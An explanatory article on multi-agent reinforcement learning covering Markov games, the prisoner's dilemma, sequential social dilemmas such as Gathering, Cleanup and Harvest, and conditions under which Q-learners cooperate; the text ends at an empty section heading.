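# Cooperation and conflict between multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

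## Several learning agents in one environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives its own reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because one agent's reward usually depends on what the others do, the agents may learn to help one another, exploit one another, or fight in ways that leave all of them worse off. The field combines reinforcement learning's account of how agents learn with game theory's account of conflict.

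### Learning from reward

A single agent observes the state of its environment at each step (for example, a robot's position and the positions of nearby objects) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and it often assigns probabilities to actions instead of naming one. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $g^t$, where the discount factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1. At $g = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), pointed out that the discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. This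 reading is often more natural for agents that meet repeatedly.

Many learning methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and the learner shifts $\theta$ a little at a time in the direction that raises the expected return $J$. That direction is the policy gradient, for which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the standard formula:

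$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points towards parameters that make the action more likely. Each action therefore changes the parameters in proportion to the agent's own return that follows it, with no term for other agents' rewards. Over many updates, the policy shifts towards actions that have led to high returns.

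### Markov games

The theory behind single-agent learning assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed, which, as Littman observed, leaves no room for other agents that adapt. He proposed to build on the Markov game instead, a model that game theorists had known since the 1950s as the stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
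- a reward function for each agent, which may depend on everyone's actions.

Each agent has its own policy and tries to maximise its own expected return. The model reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem if there is only one agent, and to a repeated game with a fixed payoff table if there is only one state. Researchers often also assume that each agent sees only part of the state.

Whether agents have the same interests depends on their reward functions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), describes a foraging world in which agents walk around a grid and collect items. If every agent receives +1 whenever anyone collects an item, they all have the same interests. If only the agents that took part in the collection receive the +1, their interests differ, even though the grid, the items and the possible moves are the same.

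In a game of common interest, all agents receive the same reward. For example, two agents might each choose A or B and earn 10 apiece if their choices match and nothing if they differ. Their only difficulty is settling on the same letter. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, whatever one agent wins the other loses, so they have no reason to cooperate. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Each driver would like the other to give way, but both have reason to avoid the crash. Each driver is the other's co-player, a term that covers both partners and rivals.

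### Equilibrium and welfare

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with $U_i$ for agent $i$'s expected return, $\pi$ for everyone's policies and $\pi_{-i}$ for those of everyone except $i$:

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i'$$

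John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite payoff table has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose at random. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver stays on course and the other swerves. In the third, each driver stays on course with probability 1/3, and each has an expected reward of about 4.67. If both drivers swerve, each receives 6, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 more by staying on course.

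An outcome's stability is separate from how good it is for the agents. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' returns. A change can raise social welfare without being a Pareto improvement. In Chicken, for example, moving from (7, 2) to (6, 6) raises social welfare from 9 to 12, but one driver's return falls from 7 to 6.

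### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they seem to have been interested in it because they suspected it refuted the idea that equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's reward first and the co-player's second.

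| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the agent earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best reply either way, the same holds for the co-player, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet a switch to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, and it would raise social welfare from 2 to 6. Games with this feature, in which individual incentives lead away from an outcome that all would prefer, are social dilemmas. (In larger environments cooperation and defection are whole policies instead of single moves, and researchers speak of sequential social dilemmas.)

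The numbers have a convenient property. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the co-player with probability $q$, the agent's expected reward works out at

$$1 + 3q - p$$

Cooperating lowers the cooperator's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The slope of an agent's reward in its own probability of cooperating, $p$, is therefore −1 for any value of the other agent's probability, $q$. An agent that follows its own gradient in the single game will cooperate less and less until it stops, even against a co-player that always cooperates.

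### Playing again

Repetition changes the sums, since an agent can now respond to what its co-player did earlier. The most famous policy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other agent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for a return of

$$3 + 3g + 3g^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-g}$$

An agent that always defects earns 4 in the opening round and 1 in each round after that:

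$$4 + g + g^2 + \dots = 4 + \frac{g}{1-g}$$

Multiplying both returns by $1-g$ gives $3$ for steady cooperation and $4 - 3g$ for defection, so steady cooperation does at least as well when $g$ is 1/3 or higher. At $g = 0.9$, cooperation returns 30 and defection returns 13. At $g = 0.2$, cooperation returns 3.75 and defection returns 4.25.

The threshold for $g$ stays at 1/3 even if the agent considers subtler strategies than constant defection, such as defecting once and then returning to cooperation, or defecting every other round. Against tit-for-tat, each act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round. The later gain has a present value of $3g$, so cooperating is worthwhile when $3g$ is at least 1. If $g$ is the chance of another round, a threshold of 1/3 corresponds to an expected length of only one and a half rounds. Such a short game is enough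 only because the co-player already plays tit-for-tat.

Cooperation requires an open-ended future. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, recall the classic result that when the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect in every round. Neither can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure later cooperation, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

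Tit-for-tat became well known by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. The second had 63 entries, whose designers had all seen the results of the first. Tit-for-tat did worse in a later tournament, held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book and close to his original design, where it finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It also does badly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move, one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game, both average no more than they would by tossing a coin for each move, which is 2 per round instead of 3 in the table above.

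### Too many equilibria

Tit-for-tat is one of many policies that can sustain cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone wrote it down formally. Any feasible division of average rewards is the outcome of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that each agent gets more than the lowest level to which the others can hold it and that the agents discount the future little enough. Fudenberg and Maskin attribute this to fear of retaliation. The agents follow an agreed pattern of play, and if one departs from it, the others switch to whatever limits that agent's reward the most. The loss that follows then outweighs the momentary gain.

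This simple version has a gap, because punishing may also hurt the punisher, who would then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin closed the gap for two-player games. In their construction, both players punish for a set number of rounds after any deviation, and failing to punish also counts as a deviation.

In the shared prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by defecting. Both agents earn more than this if they always cooperate, which pays 3 each, or if one always cooperates while the other defects every second round, which pays them an average of 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. The exploited agent still earns more than it would under permanent mutual defection, so if it is patient enough, it has no reason to deviate. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

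The theorem shows designers of learning agents that good equilibria exist, but it gives no procedure for reaching one. Du and colleagues name the abundance of sub-optimal equilibria as a central difficulty of mixed-motive learning. If two agents always defect and one tries cooperating, it earns 0 instead of 1, so the experiment counts as a failure under its learning rule. Both agents would have to switch together before either benefited from cooperating.

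### A moving target

Learning agents also face non-stationarity, even in games with a single equilibrium: from one agent's perspective, the environment changes as the others learn. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed policy of cooperating half the time, it averages 3.2 while its co-player cooperates in 90% of rounds. If the co-player then learns to cooperate in only 10%, the agent's average drops to 0.8, even though its policy and the payoff table are unchanged. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal et al., 2017) also calls this the moving target problem.

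Proofs that a single-agent method will settle on a good policy assume an environment with fixed rules, and this assumption fails when several agents learn at once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still treats the loss of those guarantees as the fundamental difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning. The most common response is to use independent learners anyway, each of which improves its own return and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms*, report that such learners may never converge outside a few special settings, but sometimes perform well enough in practice.

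An agent's high scores against some opponents may not reveal that it loses to others, as an early experiment by Littman showed. He trained two independent learners against each other at a simplified version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One of the resulting policies won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won no games. He attributed this largely to the learning method, which produces policies without any randomness. In this game, a challenger can learn to block every predictable attack.

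A designer who controls all the agents can avoid much of this trouble by giving them a common reward and training them together. This isn't possible when the agents act for different people or organisations, known as their principals, because each principal decides only what its own agent learns to pursue. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced a funding call on the subject, Google DeepMind says it expects millions of agents built by different organisations to soon be communicating, negotiating and transacting with one another. It also says that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

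## Social dilemmas, from payoff tables to simulated worlds

The prisoner's dilemma is one of several social dilemmas. To define them exactly, researchers name the four payoffs in a two-player table. R (reward) is what each agent gets if both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma above, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0.

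### The social dilemma inequalities

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a table as a social dilemma if it meets all of these conditions:

- $R > P$: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns to exploit each other.
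- $T > R$ or $P > S$, or both: an agent has some reason to defect.

The least obvious condition, $2R > T + S$, ensures that two agents do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns defecting. In the shared prisoner's dilemma, if one agent defects in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, they average 2 each, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, they would average 3.5 by alternating, more than from steady cooperation.

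The last condition covers two separate motives. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, $T - R$. Fear is the loss avoided by defecting on a defector, $P - S$. Both words refer only to differences between payoffs, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes clear, and imply nothing about what an agent feels. Leibo and colleagues use three standard games to separate them:

| | R | S | T | P | Greed ($T-R$) | Fear ($P-S$) |
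|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The payoffs for Chicken are smaller than in the driving example, but their order is the same.)

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for smaller game alone. An agent that trusts its co-player has no reason to defect, since it gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, but it may defect for fear of cooperating alone and getting nothing. If the co-player cooperates with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $4q$ for cooperating and $1 + 2q$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ exceeds 1/2. In Chicken, cooperating is worth $1 + 2q$ and defecting $4q$, so an agent should cooperate only if it thinks its co-player probably won't. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by 1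 whatever $q$ is.

An agent's motive for defecting matters because a remedy for one motive may not work against the other. Convincing an agent that its co-player will cooperate solves Stag Hunt, but it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and gives the agent a reason to defect in Chicken.

The inequalities also allow games that only loosely fit the informal idea of a social dilemma. In Chicken, as in the driving example, a lone defector would be worse off if both players returned to cooperating. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it. In all three games, though, mutual cooperation gives the highest total reward, and agents have at least one motive to defect.

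### What a payoff table leaves out

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation takes time and is a property of a whole policy. An agent sharing a fishery, for instance, takes thousands of small steps, most of which are neither cooperative nor uncooperative by themselves. Hertz, Koster and colleagues add in *Beyond the Matrix* (2024) that such a sequence may have no single moment that separates cooperation from defection.

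A payoff table also omits degrees of cooperation. It doesn't show that agents can see what a co-player is starting to do and respond before it has finished, or that they have to decide with only a partial view of the world and of what the others are doing.

Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, which has three ingredients: a Markov game, a set of policies $\Pi^C$ that count as cooperating, and a set $\Pi^D$ that count as defecting. The two sets must not overlap. The researcher takes a policy $\pi^C$ from one set and a policy $\pi^D$ from the other, has them play the Markov game in every pairing, and records the expected returns. With $U_1$ for the first agent's expected return and its own policy written first, this gives

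$$R = U_1(\pi^C, \pi^C), \quad S = U_1(\pi^C, \pi^D), \quad T = U_1(\pi^D, \pi^C), \quad P = U_1(\pi^D, \pi^D)$$

These four numbers form the empirical payoff matrix. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if this matrix satisfies the social dilemma inequalities for at least one starting state.

The definition leaves researchers to choose the sets of cooperating and defecting policies. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, they have to choose a measure of behaviour and set thresholds on it. If the measure is how often an agent attacks, they might count policies that attack in fewer than 1% of steps as cooperating and those that attack in more than 10% as defecting. A policy that attacks in 5% of steps would then belong to neither set. Whether a world counts as a social dilemma can therefore depend on these choices as well as on the world's rules.

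### Gathering: aggression under scarcity

Leibo and colleagues applied the definition to two small worlds. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it is facing. Two hits "tag" the other agent, removing it from the game for a fixed period. Tagging earns no reward, so its only benefit is that the agent that fired has the apples to itself during that period.

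The agents learned independently, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from every available action. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and could move, turn, fire or stand still. At first it chose every action at random, but by the end of training it did so in only 10% of steps. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. They call the length of the absence the cost of conflict, although a longer absence harms only the tagged agent and benefits the one that fired. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

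After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or absences were longer. Most of these differences appeared early in training. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

To build the payoff matrices, the researchers took peaceful policies from worlds with many apples and short absences, and aggressive ones from worlds with few apples and long absences. They then paired these policies in Gathering at each setting of the two variables. Some of the resulting matrices did not satisfy the inequalities, so Gathering is not a social dilemma at every setting. Most of those that did were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent, which never fired, got no time alone with the apples when facing an aggressive one, while two aggressive agents tended to tag each other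 in turn, which gave each some time alone.

### Wolfpack: hunting together

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third agent, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is small if only one wolf is within the radius and larger for each wolf if both are. The rationale is that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

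Here the researchers varied the capture radius and the size of the team reward relative to the lone reward. Cooperation, measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture, rose with both. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating that would both appear as "cooperate" in a payoff table. In some runs they found each other first and hunted side by side. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

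The cooperating policies used for the payoff matrices came from worlds where the radius and team reward were both large, and the defecting policies came from worlds where both were small. The paper's introduction describes both Gathering and Wolfpack as prisoner's dilemmas, but Wolfpack's matrices also included Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

### One change to the agents, opposite results

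The researchers also changed the agents themselves. Making them more patient, with a discount factor closer to 1, led to more defection in both games, whereas against tit-for-tat, patience makes cooperation worthwhile. In Gathering, aiming to tag takes time now and the extra apples come later, so tagging is worth more to a patient agent. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away counts for 0.78 of an apple now, compared with only 0.07 at a discount factor of 0.9. Even patient agents did not learn to tag when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

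By contrast, giving each agent a larger store of past experience to learn from reduced defection in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience seems to have helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. According to DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the study, the more capable agents in Gathering tagged more often regardless of how scarce apples were.

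Leibo and colleagues explain this by the skill each policy requires. In Gathering, defection is more demanding, because hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperation is more demanding, because a pair of wolves has to coordinate while a wolf that hunts alone can ignore its partner. A larger network makes the harder policy easier to learn in both games. The evidence is indirect, since they compared only two network sizes and inferred the difficulty from the agents' behaviour, but the explanation fits both games.

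This is the paper's strongest argument against relying on payoff tables. Both worlds contain prisoner's dilemmas, so someone with only the tables would expect the same change to have similar effects in each. The tables give the return from a policy once an agent has mastered it, but not how hard it was to learn. The result also means there is no general answer to whether more capable agents cooperate more. In these two worlds, at least, it depended on whether cooperation or defection took more skill.

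### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to larger groups. It used two five-agent worlds to study agents that dislike unequal rewards. Both worlds have since become standard tests, and the Melting Pot evaluation suite includes versions of them.

In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat in a field. The apples depend on water from a river some distance away, where waste appears with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that level, so nobody can earn anything until someone leaves the field and removes some waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, but it provides a public good because every agent can eat the apples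 that grow as a result.

In Harvest, agents again earn 1 per apple, but nobody needs to clean. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many others remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1 and destroys the patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. This makes Harvest a commons, a shared resource that each agent has an incentive to overuse. In both worlds, the selfish choice brings immediate reward but does its damage later, so it is hard for agents to learn the connection between the two. Agents in both worlds can also fine each other with another beam, which reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

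Cooperation means doing extra work in Cleanup and holding back in Harvest, and this difference affects what one cooperative agent can achieve alone. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in versions of both worlds with added rules that the agents had to discover. In one test, five different models each controlled one agent. In the Cleanup version, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude itself earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the Harvest version, the other models took most of the apples that Claude left to regrow. Claude soon stopped holding back, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with teams of the other models.

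### Reading a Schelling diagram

Payoff tables become unmanageable as groups grow. Five agents with two options each need 32 cells, and twelve agents need 4,096. If only the number of cooperators matters, and not which agents they are, two curves can replace the table. The result is a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Let $C(x)$ be an agent's return from cooperating when $x$ of its co-players cooperate, and $D(x)$ its return from defecting. In a group of $N$ agents, the conditions for a sequential social dilemma become:

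- $C(N-1) > D(0)$: everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$: a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- $D(x) > C(x)$ when $x$ is small (fear), or when $x$ is large (greed), or both.

With two agents, $C(1)$ is R, $C(0)$ is S, $D(1)$ is T and $D(0)$ is P. This gives the earlier inequalities except the one about taking turns, $2R > T + S$, which has no counterpart for larger groups.

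The shared prisoner's dilemma extends easily to five agents. Suppose that each agent starts with 1, and that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other four a total of 3 in equal parts. The two curves are then:

| Cooperating co-players ($x$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C(x)$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| $D(x)$ | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

In every column, an agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both greed and fear are present. The only equilibrium is at the left edge, where all five agents defect and earn 1 each. Along each row, an agent earns 0.75 more for every other agent that cooperates. If all five cooperate, they earn 3 each.

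In a simulated world, researchers have to create cooperators and defectors before they can draw the curves. Hughes and colleagues did this by changing the rules for some agents. In Harvest, they stopped cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small group reward. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained cooperators on the group's shared reward and defectors on their individual rewards. *OpenSocialJax* used the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, for every agent and instructed each one to care either about the whole group or only about its own score.

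For Cleanup, *SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax* agree. Both found greed without fear, the same combination as in Chicken. If enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the field. If nobody is, refusing to clean gains nothing, because no apples grow. (In *SocialJax* it takes at least three cleaners before they do.)

*SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax* report different results for Harvest. In the open map of *SocialJax*, an agent did better by cooperating if all its co-players cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected, much as in Stag Hunt. A single defector could do severe damage by taking the last apple in a patch. In *OpenSocialJax*, an agent did better by defecting however many co-players cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The two versions have different rules and produce cooperators by different methods, so it's hard to say which explains the difference.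 Either way, calling Harvest one particular kind of dilemma is too simple, because the diagram describes both the world and the policies that researchers chose to compare in it.

### Is tagging a rival defection?

The choice of policies matters most for behaviour whose meaning is disputable, such as tagging. Leibo and colleagues class frequent tagging as defection, which is reasonable if an agent fires unprovoked to take a rival's apples. But agents might also fire in self-defence or to punish.

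A tit-for-tat policy might fire its beam only at an agent that has recently fired at it. Such a policy never fires alongside a peaceful partner but may fire constantly alongside an aggressive one. A threshold on the firing rate would class it as cooperating in the first pairing and defecting in the second, even though the definition requires the sets of cooperating and defecting policies to be disjoint. Researchers could avoid the contradiction by testing every policy against the same partners, but the classification would then depend on which partners they picked. Counting only unprovoked shots would be closer to what people usually mean by aggression.

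Punishment is easier to recognise when it reduces reward. In Harvest with the fining beam, Hughes and colleagues found that a single agent averse to earning less than others could keep the group's harvest sustainable by fining those that took too much. This is hard to call defection, even though the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines. Deterrence can also fail. In the Harvest version of *OpenSocialJax*, where a beam sends its target back to a starting point, one Claude agent identified the rival stripping the patches and noted, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it."

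Tagging can help a group even when no agent intends it to. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied an earlier version of Harvest in which agents can fire a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Their independent learners first became so efficient at picking apples that they depleted the supply. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. Then they learned to tag one another. With some agents always absent, the apples had time to grow back, and the group's harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

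In a related experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag others. It took over a small territory, kept the other agents out, and harvested it sustainably, while they exhausted most of the rest of the map. The tagging agent earned more than any of the others typically did. One could describe this as conservation or as seizing common land, and the payoffs alone are not enough to choose between these descriptions.

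Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for taggers and non-taggers. After 500 training episodes, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered all the others' returns, presumably because they then faced more competition for apples. If not tagging counted as cooperation, a cooperator would do worse when all the others cooperated than when they all defected. That violates the condition $C(N-1) > C(0)$, so at this stage the world was not a social dilemma in which tagging was defection.

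After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did, so every agent tagged at equilibrium. The group's average return, however, was highest when seven agents didn't tag and the rest did. As in other social dilemmas, individual incentives left the group worse off, here through too much tagging. But the group also did better with some tagging than with none, so neither tagging nor not tagging can simply be equated with defecting.

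## When independent learners defect and when they cooperate

Agents that play the shared prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds face the same incentives as in a single game. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $1 + 3q - p$ if its co-player cooperates with probability $q$. The slope in $p$ is −1 for every $q$ because the expected reward has no $pq$ term. If each agent follows its own gradient in steps of 0.01, each step lowers its probability of cooperating, which raises its own expected reward by 0.01 and lowers its co-player's by 0.03. Since both agents update, each loses 0.02 per update. Two agents that start with a cooperation probability of 0.9 stop cooperating after 90 updates, and each agent's expected reward falls from 2.8 to 1.

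Learners usually adjust a parameter $\theta$ that sets the probability $p$ of cooperating, for instance through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope in $\theta$ is then $-p(1-p)$, which is still negative but very small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. An agent that starts out almost certain to cooperate can therefore keep cooperating for a long time, and someone running a short experiment could mistake this for stable cooperation. Independent learners also drift towards defection in the experiments with LOLA, a method that anticipates how the co-player will learn. Language models trained against one another drift towards defection too.

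### What memory adds

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating pays if $3g$ exceeds 1, but other co-players may respond less reliably to what the agent does. Let $r$ be the amount by which the co-player's probability of cooperating is higher after the agent cooperated than after it defected. A co-player that ignores the past has $r = 0$, and tit-for-tat has $r = 1$. If the agent's later moves stay the same, the condition becomes

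$$3gr > 1$$

At a discount factor of $g = 0.9$, $r$ must exceed 0.37. Two untrained agents are unlikely to be that responsive to each other, so each learns to defect. Once both defect, there is no cooperation for either to reward.

Many experiments on this problem use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After every move it blends the old estimate with what has just happened:

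$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\text{reward} + g \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested many versions of a Q-learning agent. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had much more trouble against another learner, which kept changing its behavior and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. The agents that did best saw a longer history, kept their estimates in a table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

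### When cooperation is stable

A more recent analysis gives exact conditions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove that a set of policies is stable under Q-learning if, in every situation, the action each policy prescribes has a strictly higher expected return than any alternative. Learners that are close to such policies then tend to stay there. For agents that remember only the previous round, the results in the shared prisoner's dilemma are:

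| Policy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one cooperated | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | defect | defect | defect | always |
| **Grim trigger** | cooperate | defect | defect | $g > 1/3$ |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | cooperate | cooperate | defect | $g > 1/2$ |
| **Tit-for-tat** | cooperate | defect | copy the co-player | never |

The general thresholds are $c/b$ for grim trigger and $c/(b-c)$ for win-stay, lose-shift, where $c$ is the payoff a cooperator gives up and $b$ is the payoff its co-player gains. In the shared game, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 3.

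Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patient agents because it punishes a defection for only one round. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner gains 1, but in the next round both agents defect and each earns 2 less than it would by cooperating. They then return to cooperation, so the defection is a mistake if the discounted loss, $2g$, exceeds 1. Grim trigger never forgives, so its punishment is larger, but a single exploratory defection permanently ends cooperation. Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and explore little, whereas their simulated learners reliably arrived at win-stay, lose-shift.

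When the co-player plays tit-for-tat and $g$ is above 1/3, the best reply to a defection is to cooperate, since retaliating sets off a run of alternating defections. Tit-for-tat fails because a learner facing it under these conditions drifts towards always cooperating, which gives its co-player a reason to defect.

Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, so these conditions don't explain how agents that start there ever leave. Geng and colleagues suggest that learners can be pushed out of defection by random fluctuations, which arise because they update from small batches of experience. The size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In simulations with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, agents that began by defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This was a favourable case, because their discount factor was 0.999, far above the threshold of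 0.25 for that game.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that learners can make the same journey by a different route, if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. With the shared payoffs and $g = 0.9$, it goes as follows:

1. Both agents defect, and the estimated return from defecting after mutual defection sinks towards its true value of 10. If the untested estimate for cooperating there is higher than 10, cooperation eventually looks better and both agents switch.
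2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 19.5, the return from alternating.
3. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 19.5 and its true value of 30, the agents come to prefer it and cooperate from then on.

The proof also requires small learning steps and little exploration. More importantly, it assumes self-play, with one table of estimates controlling both agents. Two defectors normally have to switch together for either to gain, and a shared table guarantees that any switch happens together. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis, although they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time.

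*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in simulations. Two Q-learners cooperated most when they valued future rewards and had a low learning rate, which preserves past experience. Here too, they sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift.

### Exploration can create cooperation or destroy it

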